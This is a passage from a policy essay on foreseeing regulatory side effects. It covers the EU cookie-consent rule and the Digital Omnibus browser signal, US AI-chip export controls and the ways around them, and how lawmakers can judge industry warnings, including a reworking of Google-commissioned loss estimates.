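The first two results are nearly identical, but only by coincidence, since PwC assumed far more time per decision and far fewer decisions. The third row combines a measured time with the 53 websites that participants visited in an average week. It is an upper limit because no real website discards every visitor's choice within days.

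The number of banners is the weakest input in all three estimates. If Europeans saw 300 new banners a year and spent 7.34 seconds on each, the total for 404 million people would be about 250 million hours a year. With 1,020 banners, it would be about 840 million. The true figure may well be in the hundreds of millions of hours, but nobody has settled it by publishing a measurement of how often a representative sample of Europeans sees a banner.

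### The rule or the firms?

People who blame the rule point out that consent must be specific and informed, so each website has to explain its own cookies and ask for consent itself. The exemption for strictly necessary storage is also narrow, and in many countries it has not covered software that counts visitors. So a small museum that wants to know how many people read its opening hours may need a banner, even if its website carries no advertising.

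Others blame the firms. A website that gives up optional cookies needs no banner, and the software platform GitHub removed both in December 2020. Firms could also have accepted the automatic "Do Not Track" request that browsers could send to websites from 2011. Most advertising companies ignored it, and the group drafting a standard for it closed in 2019 without success.

Advertisers have a strong reason to care about the layout of consent banners, because it affects how many people agree to cookies. Christine Utz and colleagues tested notices on a German shopping website with more than 80,000 visitors. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% would agree to cookies from other companies if every box started out unticked. Many more people agree when a banner offers a simple choice between yes and no.

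The rule is the reason there are so many banners, but firms chose designs that make many of them hard to refuse. Fairer designs would not remove most of the burden, since even the balanced banner in the American trial took people several seconds. The rule is more to blame than firms for the time people lose, but less to blame if their consent means little.

This argument is of little use to someone drafting a rule, however, because they have to predict what firms will do, even when firms ought not to do it. A website that earned money from tracking had every reason to look for the simplest wording and layout that would get a "yes", and the 2009 text did not require refusing to be as easy as accepting.

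### Four attempts to move the choice into the browser

The European Parliament's failed 2008 amendment and the British plan of 2010 both relied on browser settings. The British government set up a working group with browser makers, but the settings were not ready in time, and websites put up notices instead. In 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation that would have let users choose their privacy settings once, in the browser. Governments and Parliament never agreed on a final text, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

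The fourth attempt is part of the Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029 from the package. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have required the makers of the main browsers to offer a machine-readable signal of a user's choice, and websites to respect it. Media companies could have ignored the signal, so banners would probably have survived on news sites. A companion article would have required websites to offer a one-click way to refuse and to wait six months before asking again.

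Because the Commission skipped a full impact assessment, others have had to assess the effects on particular groups. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, mentions a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the package would weaken employees' data protection rights. The banner question also needed an assessment, because the effect of a browser signal depends heavily on its default, as the British ministry had pointed out in 2011. At least 28% of the users in PwC's survey never checked their browser's privacy settings, so whoever chose the default would be choosing for them.

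In June 2026 the Council moved to delete Article 88b after intensive lobbying. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) names Germany and Google among those who wanted to keep the banners, and calls Article 88b the only proposal in the package not mainly meant to help companies. On 21 October the member states agreed their negotiating position, which *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026) presents as a simplification of the rules on data, privacy and cyber reporting. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) summarises the position's aim as fewer banners, but not too few.

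The Council's next step is to negotiate with Parliament and the Commission, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Parliament is further from an agreed position. Its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy parts of the package, which the privacy campaign group noyb analysed in its *Ranking*. Any of these could restore the browser signal or replace it with wording that nobody has assessed.

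Seventeen years after the vote, the rule has become hard to change for the reasons Collingridge gave. Changing it would now affect interests that did not exist in their present form in May 2009. Companies sell consent tools to websites, advertisers have built their systems around the records those tools produce, and publishers fear losing income if users could refuse everywhere at once.

### What each method could have shown

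The pop-ups were foreseeable before Parliament's final vote. DCMS noted in 2011 that users could already set their browsers to alert them before saving a cookie, and browsers on almost every computer had offered this setting for years. A parliamentary assistant who switched it on in 2008 and read the news for an hour would have learned roughly what a strict opt-in would feel like.

| Method | When | What it showed or would have shown |
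|---|---|---|
| Commission's impact assessment | 2007 | Nothing about a consent duty, because the proposal had none |
| Assessment of Parliament's amendment | Possible from September 2008 | The number of websites and users affected, and how much depended on the words about browsers |
| Red-teaming of the text | Possible before May 2009 | Probably the hidden reject button, since the text did not require equal ease |
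| British consultation and assessment | September 2010 to spring 2011 | Repeated pop-ups, and browser settings as a less disruptive choice |
| PwC's user survey | February 2011 | A large time cost, but also a misleading preference for the opt-in |
| PwC's business interviews | Early 2011 | Other tracking techniques, but no usable costs |
| Trial of banner designs | Possible by 2008, with some difficulty | Seconds per banner and the effect of an extra click |

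The red-team entry is the least certain. Research on defaults was well established by 2009, and software companies were already using pre-ticked boxes to install unwanted browser toolbars, so someone playing an advertising company would have had good examples to work from. A red team would have been less likely to predict how many websites would adopt such designs, or how long regulators would tolerate them.

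The British government made the best forecasts, about ten months after the EU adopted the directive. By then Britain could choose how to apply the rule but could not remove it. Its preferred solution also depended on a few browser makers, most of them American, and the directive did not oblige them to cooperate.

Better foresight in 2009 might not have led to a better law. If Parliament had kept its ten words about browser settings, most banners would have been unnecessary. But browsers accepted most cookies by default and many users never looked at the settings, so tracking would have continued much as before, and trackers could have claimed that users had legally consented. To avoid both the banners and this tracking, lawmakers would have had to regulate the browser's default, which advertisers would have opposed more strongly than they opposed the banners.

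## Could the side effects of chip export controls have been foreseen?

The United States government wrote its controls on advanced chips in private, whereas the European Union spent two years on the cookie clause, much of it in public. The US government announced the controls on 7 October 2022, and the first of them took effect the same day.

The controls restrict sales to China of chips used to train large AI models and of machines for making such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it wanted to limit China's access to computing power for nuclear weapons development, other military uses and surveillance. Exporters need a licence, which officials normally refuse. The requirement also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and hardly any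 factory can make advanced chips without that technology.

### Two limits

At first a chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits at once. The first was for processing performance:

performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The first limit was a score of 4,800. The second was a bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Bandwidth matters because thousands of chips train a large model together and have to keep sharing their results.

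Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for this work, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992 (312 × 16). It has twelve links to other chips, each carrying 50 gigabytes per second, for a total bandwidth of exactly 600. A month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same score but a bandwidth of 400, the equivalent of eight links, so it needed no licence. Nvidia then made a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800.

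| Chip | Performance score | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Controlled under the 2022 limits | Controlled under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The bandwidth limit was meant to exempt chips like the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best graphics card for gamers. The card has only a slow connection to other chips, but it scores about 5,300 on performance, so a limit on performance alone would have restricted it.

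In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth limit, citing public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the first rule. It added a limit on performance density, the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density limit would cover the A800 and H800. But both chips score above 4,800, so removing the bandwidth limit was enough to cover them.

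Nvidia redesigned its chips again. The H20 scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the new controls applied to data-centre chips with its density of about 2.9. For gamers, Nvidia made a version of the RTX 4090 that scored about 4,700, because chips not meant for data centres were exempt below 4,800. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue.

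### A rule without an impact assessment

The 2022 rule was exempt from the usual cost-benefit analysis because the executive order that requires the analysis excludes rules that concern military or foreign affairs. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts export controls from the normal duties to publish a draft, invite public participation and delay the date a rule takes effect. Because the bureau did not have to publish a draft, it also did not have to study the rule's effect on small businesses.

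The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated only the paperwork burden. It expected 1,700 additional licence applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each, or 833 hours in total. That is less than half of one employee's working year, though the rule cut a large industry off from one of its main markets. A year later, the bureau acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the real number of applications had been lower. Many exporters probably saw no point in applying for a licence that officials meant to refuse.

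Officials may have done more analysis in private. Under the 2018 law, the government is to use export controls only after "full consideration" of their impact on the economy, and the bureau had consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. But none of this produced a published forecast that anyone could compare with the outcome.

The public could comment only on a rule already in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security first set a deadline of 12 December 2022, later extended it to 31 January 2023, and received 43 relevant comments. Some argued that consulting industry beforehand would have prevented unintended consequences. The bureau replied that it had asked for comments because it expected some unintended impacts, but that it could not delay the rule.

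### Redesign

Nvidia itself warned about redesigned chips five weeks before the rule. On 26 August 2022 the government told the company by letter that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China, and Nvidia disclosed this to investors on 31 August. In the filing, which Mejia quotes at length in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, Nvidia explained that future chips would need a licence if they roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes another passage, in which Nvidia said it was trying to supply its Chinese customers with products that needed no licence.

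The filing identified who would respond and how, though it did not mention an A800. Officials could have worked out the rest with few resources by having one of them play Nvidia. That official would have looked for the least damaging way to stay under one of the two limits. Lower performance makes a chip worse at every task, whereas lower bandwidth matters mainly when many chips work together, and Nvidia could reduce bandwidth without designing a new processor.

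Officials seem not to have foreseen that chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it restricted. They wrote in 2023 that they had "learned" this after the first rule. They may have known earlier and left those chips unrestricted to protect sales of gaming chips, but they could have protected those sales without leaving data-centre chips unrestricted. The 2023 rule treats data-centre chips more strictly than others, and the bureau could have made the same distinction in the first rule.

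The gap stayed open for a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025.

### Stockpiling

Officials foresaw stockpiling, which explains much of why they moved quickly. When commenters asked for longer notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key manufacturing equipment and hoard parts for supercomputers. In May 2020, the government had already given companies 120 days before tighter controls on Huawei took full effect, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a large number of chips.

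The redesigned chips made stockpiling possible again. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, partly because they feared new controls. The bureau gave 30 days' notice of most of the October 2023 changes, but within a week the government told Nvidia that the limits applied immediately to its main data-centre chips. Delaying a rule's start is usually an easy way to find mistakes, but here it would have defeated part of the rule's purpose by giving companies more time to stockpile.

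### Smuggling

Evidence that China could get chips through intermediaries was also public before the rule. In June 2022 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study of Chinese military procurement records. They found that military units and defence companies were buying American-designed AI chips, mostly through intermediaries.

The scale of chip smuggling into China is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have reached China.

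As with the cookie rule, forecasting the side effects required estimating how well the controls would be enforced. For years the bureau had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that some smuggling would succeed, but not how much.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent time on one in another country. Because the chip never enters China, the 2022 rule usually did not require a license for this.

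The earliest sign of the gap was an advisory opinion from January 2009, in which the bureau explained that providing computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export. Anyone who read that opinion alongside the new rule could have found the gap before October 2022. The first specific warning in the official record came no later than 31 January 2023, when a commenter wrote that Chinese computing work could move to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States, and asked the bureau to clarify what it intended. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies under American sanctions were already using rented Nvidia chips.

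The bureau answered in October 2023 that it was "also concerned". It closed a related gap by requiring a licence for controlled chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever they wanted to install them. A Chinese company then needed a licence to equip its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could still rent computing power from a Malaysian one. On rental, the bureau asked cloud companies how they would recognise a customer training a powerful model.

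Three further attempts followed. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it had not finalized the proposal when the Biden administration left office. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control law, but the Senate did not take it up. In January 2025 the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have limited how much computing power most countries could import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule.

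Meanwhile, the practice of Chinese companies using chips in data centres abroad grew. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Shanghai company with access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips in a data centre in Jakarta.

The bureau published a rule aimed directly at rental on 19 November 2026, and it took effect that day. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined performance score of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. That equals about 760 H100s, which score 15,824 each. The Jakarta data centre's score would have been about seven times the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to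 obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

Closing the rental gap took three years and ten months from the end of the comment period in January 2023. Part of the delay was defensible. Rented chips stay outside China, where their owner can cut off a customer, and the rent pays for data centres in friendly countries. Someone who expected Chinese companies to smuggle chips or buy Huawei's instead might reasonably have preferred them to rent. But the bureau never defended the gap on these grounds, and although it called rental a problem in 2023, it left the gap mostly open until 2026.

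Johnson notes that the department issued the new rule, like the first, without prior notice and comment, using its powers under the 2018 law.

### Lost sales and broken ties

American companies were certain to lose sales. Fortune (2022) reported Nvidia's estimate that it could lose up to $400 million, its expected sales of the affected chips to China in one quarter. Redesigned chips postponed much of the loss. When one of them, the H20, came under the controls in 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments.

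Caution caused a less obvious loss. One commenter told the bureau that companies would "over-comply" because the rule was so hard to understand. In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues had found that American suppliers reacted similarly to earlier controls on named Chinese companies, breaking off relations even with Chinese customers that the controls did not target. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value altogether, cut jobs and became less profitable. Citing the same research, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) add in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that the Chinese companies found new suppliers, in China and elsewhere, which made up for the American ones.

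Another commenter thought the controls could "boomerang" if China retaliated. In July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States. The bureau had received the commenter's warning at least five months before the July announcement.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese development?

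Critics of export controls have long argued that such controls push the target country to develop its own technology. They made this argument about a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of goods with possible military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the most careful study of the question, examines that rule.

The draft of the 2007 rule covered 77 types of product, and officials removed 18 after public comments and a review. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the remaining 59 types with firms that had imported only the 18 removed types. After 2007, the first group bought far fewer of the restricted products, both from the United States and from the world overall. It also spent about 50% more on research and applied for more patents in both restricted and other technologies. Chinese suppliers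 of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patent applications as before.

The data on firms end in 2013, nine years before the chip rule, though people often quote these results in arguments about AI chips. The comparison is also imperfect because officials kept products on the list partly because they mattered more to the military and were harder to buy elsewhere. Chinese local governments subsidised patent applications in those years, so some of the patents may have little value. A firm that spends more on research after losing a supplier can still end up with worse technology than it would have bought.

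Albertson and colleagues studied Chinese firms after the United States put them on the Entity List of organisations that need a licence for most American goods. The firms shrank a great deal, but their solvency did not change significantly, which suggests that most will survive. The researchers could not see whether firms moved business into new companies that were not on the list, so some of the apparently lost business may have moved there.

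The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research institute, found no substantial harm to innovation among American and allied chip firms. The AI boom makes this finding hard to interpret. Nvidia's yearly revenue rose from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years after the rule, so it could raise research spending regardless of any sales it lost in China.

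| Evidence | Controls and period | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods with military uses, data to 2013 | Research spending up 49% and patent applications up 41% at affected Chinese firms |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List, 2012 to 2024 | Revenue down 58%, assets down 36% and employment down 33% at listed firms |
| New York Fed | Earlier controls on named Chinese firms | Losses for American suppliers, and new suppliers for their Chinese customers |
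| CSIS | Recent chip controls | No substantial harm to innovation at American and allied chip firms |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Computing capacity four years after the chip rule | One of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest |

The first two rows are compatible, because a firm can do more research while it shrinks. Neither isolates the effect of the 2022 limits on chips. China had also been subsidising its chip industry heavily since 2014, so some of its later progress would have happened without the controls. The controls very probably increased demand for Huawei's AI chips, because Nvidia, its main competitor, could no longer sell its best chips in China. It is still unclear whether the controls brought forward the date when China can match Nvidia.

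### What officials accepted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's best defence is that it knew about several of these side effects and thought them worth accepting. When commenters raised lost revenue and retaliation, the bureau answered that it took such concerns into account but that they "cannot deter" it from protecting national security. It also acknowledged that Chinese suppliers might fill gaps in the market, a risk it had tried to limit by choosing products that China needed and could not yet make. These answers date from a year after the rule, so they don't prove what officials expected in October 2022, though the losses were so obvious that they can hardly have surprised them.

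The controls may also have worked despite the leaks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, compared Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It attributed the gap between them to chips, because China has plenty of energy but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Two sites may not represent their countries, and nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built without the controls. Still, those companies bought Nvidia's best chips freely until 2022 and would probably have continued to. The official aim was to hold back military uses, and there is no public measure of those.

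This defence covers the lost sales, the retaliation and some growth of Chinese suppliers. It doesn't cover the A800 or rental, which brought the United States little security because they gave Chinese companies the computing power the rule was meant to deny them.

### The satellite precedent

An official forecasting by analogy in 2022 could have studied an obvious precedent, the export controls on commercial satellites. Congress moved these satellites to the list of military goods in 1998, after American companies had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, and stricter licensing began in March 1999. The American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% in the following decade, though a slump in telecommunications and strong European competitors also contributed. A European manufacturer began to offer satellites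 without American parts, and China launched several of them. Most commercial satellites stayed on the military list until 2014.

Judging by this history, chip controls would shift American sales to foreign rivals, China would buy from those rivals, and a mistake would take more than a decade to correct. The first two predictions came true only inside China, where Huawei gained customers. No European or Japanese company replaced Nvidia. The third prediction was wrong, since the bureau revised the limits after a year.

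An analyst could have seen the reasons for these differences in advance. Europe already built good satellites in 1999, but in 2022 no company outside the United States sold large numbers of AI chips comparable to American ones. The 2022 rule also covered foreign factories. Only Congress could change the satellite controls because they were in a statute, while the bureau could rewrite its own chip regulation.

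The better lesson from the satellite case concerns rentals rather than market shares. In April 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese police and military users were renting capacity on American-made satellites through a Hong Kong company. American law effectively barred the sale of a satellite to China but did not control who used its bandwidth. The press had therefore described the rental gap three and a half years before the chip rule.

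### What each method could have shown

| Method | When | What it showed or would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Possible before October 2022, but not required | Sales at risk, and the gaming chips that a simpler limit would catch |
| Red-teaming of the text | Possible from August 2022, when Nvidia disclosed both limits | The A800, and rental from the 2009 opinion |
| Analogy with satellites | Possible from 2019 | Rental, and rivals without American parts, though in the wrong countries |
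| Study of the 2007 rule | Possible by about 2020, published later | More research at Chinese firms, but not whether they would catch up |
| Public comments | By 31 January 2023 | Rental, over-compliance, retaliation and growth of Chinese suppliers |
| Trial or delayed start | Unsuitable | Buyers would have used the time to stockpile |

Red-teaming would have been the best way to foresee the side effects. It could also have been done in secret, because a few officials and engineers with security clearances could have read the draft as Nvidia or a Chinese buyer would, without alerting either. An impact assessment would probably have missed the A800 unless the assessors had asked which response would be cheapest for Nvidia. Officials could have predicted from procurement records that chips would be smuggled, but no method would have let them predict how many.

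Side effects of the November 2026 rule can be looked for in the same way. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of several data centres with different owners and stay below the threshold in every one. Training a single large model across these sites would be slow, but running a finished model for users needs little traffic between them. The rule's effect would then depend on whether data centres count as "linked" when only the customer connects them. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises them to consider addressing the threshold and how the rule adds data centres together.

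## How can lawmakers tell a sound warning from a false alarm?

The people who know most about a rule's likely effects often gain from stopping it. In 2022 Nvidia knew better than any official how it could redesign its chips, and Google knows better than any consumer group what a tracking cookie is worth. Lawmakers who ignore such companies lose some of the best information available, but if they believe every warning they will pass very little, because almost every important bill attracts predictions of disaster.

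A warning is stronger evidence of harm when its source rarely warns about harmless bills. Suppose, as an invented example, that one bill in five does serious unexpected harm. If a trade group warns about 90% of the harmful bills and 80% of the harmless ones, its warning raises the chance of harm only from 20% to 22%. If another source warns about 60% of the harmful bills and 10% of the harmless ones, its warning raises the chance from 20% to 60%. Nobody seems to track these rates for real lobbies, although many of their old submissions are public.

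### Two disasters that never came

When the EU decided that websites would need consent for cookies, "digital law pundits" predicted the end of the internet as people knew it, according to Groom (2010), who was writing for marketers. Groom doubted this, seeing "wiggle room" in the directive and expecting a workable solution in Britain. His forecast was better, at least for the first few years. The pundits had assumed that regulators would enforce the strictest reading of the text, but the British regulator did not. They also predicted the wrong harm, since the rule's main side effect was to make using websites more tedious.

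An industry's forecast of what a rule will cost can be far too high. In 1974 the American workplace safety agency proposed a strict limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, because it caused a rare liver cancer in workers. The plastics industry forecast losses of $65 billion to $90 billion and up to 2.2 million jobs. Later studies put the actual cost below $300 million, which means the forecast was too high by a factor of more than 200. The worst overestimate in Simpson's sample of official cost forecasts was by a factor of 11. The industry had assumed that manufacturers could not meet the limit, so their plants would close and their customers' factories would close too. The agency did relax its proposal slightly, but manufacturers also found a way to strip the gas out of the plastic, and one of them sold licences for its process.

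### Spain's competition authority

Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, warned about the news law that led Google to close Google News there. It examined the bill on its own initiative and adopted its report, *Informe PRO modificación introducida en el art. 32 del Proyecto de Ley* (2014), on 21 May, five months before the final vote. In a press release a week later, the CNMC (2014) questioned the fee that aggregators would owe publishers, said that it would keep new aggregators out of the market, and recommended letting publishers waive it. The CNMC did not predict a closure in the release's main points, but its advice would have removed the ban on waivers, which left Google no way to keep the service open without paying.

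Lawmakers kept the fee compulsory, probably because of what had happened in Germany. A 2013 law there had given publishers a right to payment that they could waive, and most waived it to stay in Google News. A compulsory fee prevented such waivers, but Google lost little by leaving because Google News carried no advertising.

As the closure approached, the newspaper association AEDE, which had campaigned for the fee, asked the government to amend the law, according to Neowin. Data from about 50 Spanish news sites then showed that traffic from outside had fallen by 10% to 15%. The consultancy NERA, using a different source, found that traffic in early 2015 was down by more than 6% on average and by 14% for small publications, Infojustice reports. NERA put the short-term cost to publishers at €10 million, according to Benton's *New study shows Spain's "Google tax" has been a disaster for publishers*.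 In later academic work, Calzada and Gil estimated that the closure had cut daily visits by 8% to 14%, with larger losses for smaller outlets.

A second publishers' association, AEEPP, had commissioned the NERA study. Its members were among those the fee was supposed to help, so their opposition was better evidence than Google's. A lawmaker who asked small publishers before the vote could have learned that publishers disagreed with one another.

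### Canada and Meta

Canada's Online News Act, which became law in June 2023, required large platforms to pay news organisations for links. Meta had warned in October 2022 that it might stop people sharing news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and in March 2023 it said it would if the bill passed unchanged. It began blocking news on 1 August.

Canadian ministers had treated the warning as intimidation, and they had a precedent. Facebook blocked news in Australia in February 2021 over a similar law, then restored it after about a week when the government softened the text. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer had estimated that news businesses would receive C$329 million a year, but that figure depended on the platforms continuing to carry news. Google eventually agreed to pay C$100 million a year, and Meta paid nothing. A year after Meta began blocking news in Canada, the Media Ecosystem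 Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and that nearly a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media.

Meta obviously wanted to defeat the Canadian bill, so a rule of discounting warnings from interested parties would have failed here. It helps to ask how much a company would lose by carrying out its threat. Meta said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it could remove news and keep nearly all its business. By contrast, when Google threatened in January 2021 to withdraw its search engine from Australia, it would have lost a very profitable market, and it signed deals with publishers instead. Meta also had another reason to follow through in Canada, because other governments were considering similar laws at the time.

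### Rebuilding the €40–50 billion forecast

The same problem has come up over the browser signal that the Council removed from its version of the Digital Omnibus. In a paper against the signal, Google warned that it would "collapse consent rates" and push many websites behind paywalls. The main figure in that paper comes from Implement Consulting Group's *Gone in one click* (2026), which estimates that European businesses would lose €40 billion to €50 billion a year. According to PPC Land, the consultancy produced the study on Google's behalf, though the study's disclaimer states that Google supplied no company data and does not endorse the estimates.

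The calculation starts with €28 billion of yearly spending on display advertising, which brings advertisers €140 billion in sales. The consultants then assume that consent falls by 60% to 65%, as tracking did in seven EU countries after Apple made iPhone apps ask permission in 2021. Social networks can still use their own data on people who refuse, but each customer costs the advertiser 31% to 73% more to reach. Taking a fall of 62.5%, the low estimate for social media is:

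sales after = €77bn × (0.375 + 0.625 ÷ 1.73) = €57bn

On other websites, advertisers take the money they used to spend on people who now refuse and put it into contextual ads, which are based on the page's content. These ads bring in 66% less per euro spent. An early version by Implement Consulting Group gives the results in enough detail to check them.

| Type of advertising | Spending | Sales now | Sales with the signal |
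|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, on social media | €14bn, unchanged | €77bn | €56–63bn |
| Personalised, elsewhere | €10bn, falling to €4bn | €53bn | €20bn |
| Contextual | €4bn, rising to €10bn | €10bn | €14–17bn |
| Total | €28bn | €140bn | €90–100bn |

The arithmetic is correct, but the result doesn't support the argument Google based on it. The €40–50 billion is an estimate of the sales that advertisers, such as shoe shops, would lose. The calculation keeps advertising spending at €28 billion, so publishers and social networks together receive as much as before. Yet Google's paper and *Europe's Cookie Rules Are Broken*, an unsigned position paper, both go straight from this estimate to warnings about publishers closing or charging readers.

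The estimated loss to advertisers is probably too high as well. If an ad would only have persuaded someone to buy shoes from one European shop instead of another, the economy loses little when it fails. The 66% figure is also doubtful. The early version describes it as the fall in revenue from ads that lose third-party cookies, a drop that mostly reflects lower prices. An advertiser who pays 66% less for each ad can buy almost three for the same money, so the return on a euro need not fall by 66%.

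The early version appears to cut the money that moves into contextual ads twice. A 66% reduction would take about €33 billion of sales down to €11 billion, but the early version gives €7–9 billion. The difference is consistent with a further reduction for lost measurement, although an ad without third-party cookies has already lost much of that measurement. In any case, Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council's October text would let websites measure contextual ads without consent. If lawmakers combined that exemption with the browser signal, the estimated loss would shrink by roughly €4–7 billion.

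### How many people would refuse?

The result depends most on the share of people who would consent. Google's paper puts the current consent rate on European websites at about 70% and estimates that a central prompt would get about 25%. The 25% figure comes from an Apple prompt about personalised ads. Apple's better-known tracking prompt, which is worded more negatively, got 13%. Google concludes that the central prompt itself puts people off, but the difference between the two Apple prompts shows that different wording can nearly double the rate.

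Consumer groups have mostly disputed the assumption that there would be a single switch. noyb objects that the Commission's proposal would still let people give consent to individual websites, and that media companies would be exempt. Google reasonably replies to the second objection that a newspaper's ad for running shoes relies on data from other websites, which would have to obey the signal. noyb's first objection is stronger, but the more often websites can ask for an exception, the less advertising they lose and the more banners people still see.

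The groups have not produced a rival estimate. *Consumer concerns on Digital Omnibus* (2026), a letter from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that governments should not use the fact that people would probably refuse tracking as a reason to reject the signal. That is reasonable, but BEUC thereby concedes much of Google's forecast about consent. noyb puts the share of people who want tracking at 3% to 10%, lower than any share Google assumed.

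Other researchers expect consent to rise. ECDF's *Researchers counter advertising industry* (2026) cites a study of about 1,000 people in which well-designed consent software raised consent by up to 20%. The American banner trial also suggests that consent would rise. Farronato and colleagues sorted users into acceptors (45%), people who weigh each case (37%) and rejectors (18%). In their model, the first two groups would do best by accepting all cookies if they had to make a single choice for all websites, which implies a consent rate of about 82%.

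Implement Consulting Group estimates a loss of €600–800 million for each further 1% fall in consent. Applying that rate to the competing figures shows roughly how much the estimated loss depends on which figure is used.

| Basis | Share who agree | Change in advertisers' sales |
|---|---|---|
| noyb's figure for people who want tracking | 3–10% | −€51bn to −€77bn |
| Google's figure from Apple's prompt | 25% | −€39bn to −€51bn |
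| Farronato and colleagues' model | 82% | +€11bn to +€14bn |
| ECDF's consent software, best case | 84% | +€12bn to +€16bn |

The evidence from Apple deserves the most weight because it records what millions of Europeans did on their own phones, while the American participants never faced a browser-wide choice. Consent would therefore probably fall, perhaps by a lot. The size of the drop would depend on who designed the setting. Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025) warns that browser makers who profit from data could make refusal confusing.

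Advertising does not necessarily collapse when consent falls sharply. In February 2022, Meta's finance chief told investors that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year (Fortune, 2022). Meta was one of the companies most exposed to the change, and the expected loss equaled about 9% of its previous year's advertising revenue. Its advertising revenue fell by about 1% in 2022 and then grew strongly.

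Supporters of the signal also overstate their evidence. Twelve American states require websites to honour a similar browser signal, Global Privacy Control. Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem*, points out that online advertising there has not collapsed. But Chrome, the most popular browser, has not offered a built-in setting for the signal, so most people never send it. Zimmeck, in *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?*, calls the forecast loss exaggerated because targeted ads raise publishers' revenue by only about 4%. That number probably comes from a 2019 study of a single American media company. It also measures publishers' income, while the forecast he rejects is about advertisers' sales.

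### Forecasters with nothing at stake

Lawmakers can also ask people who gain nothing from the answer, and keep score. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

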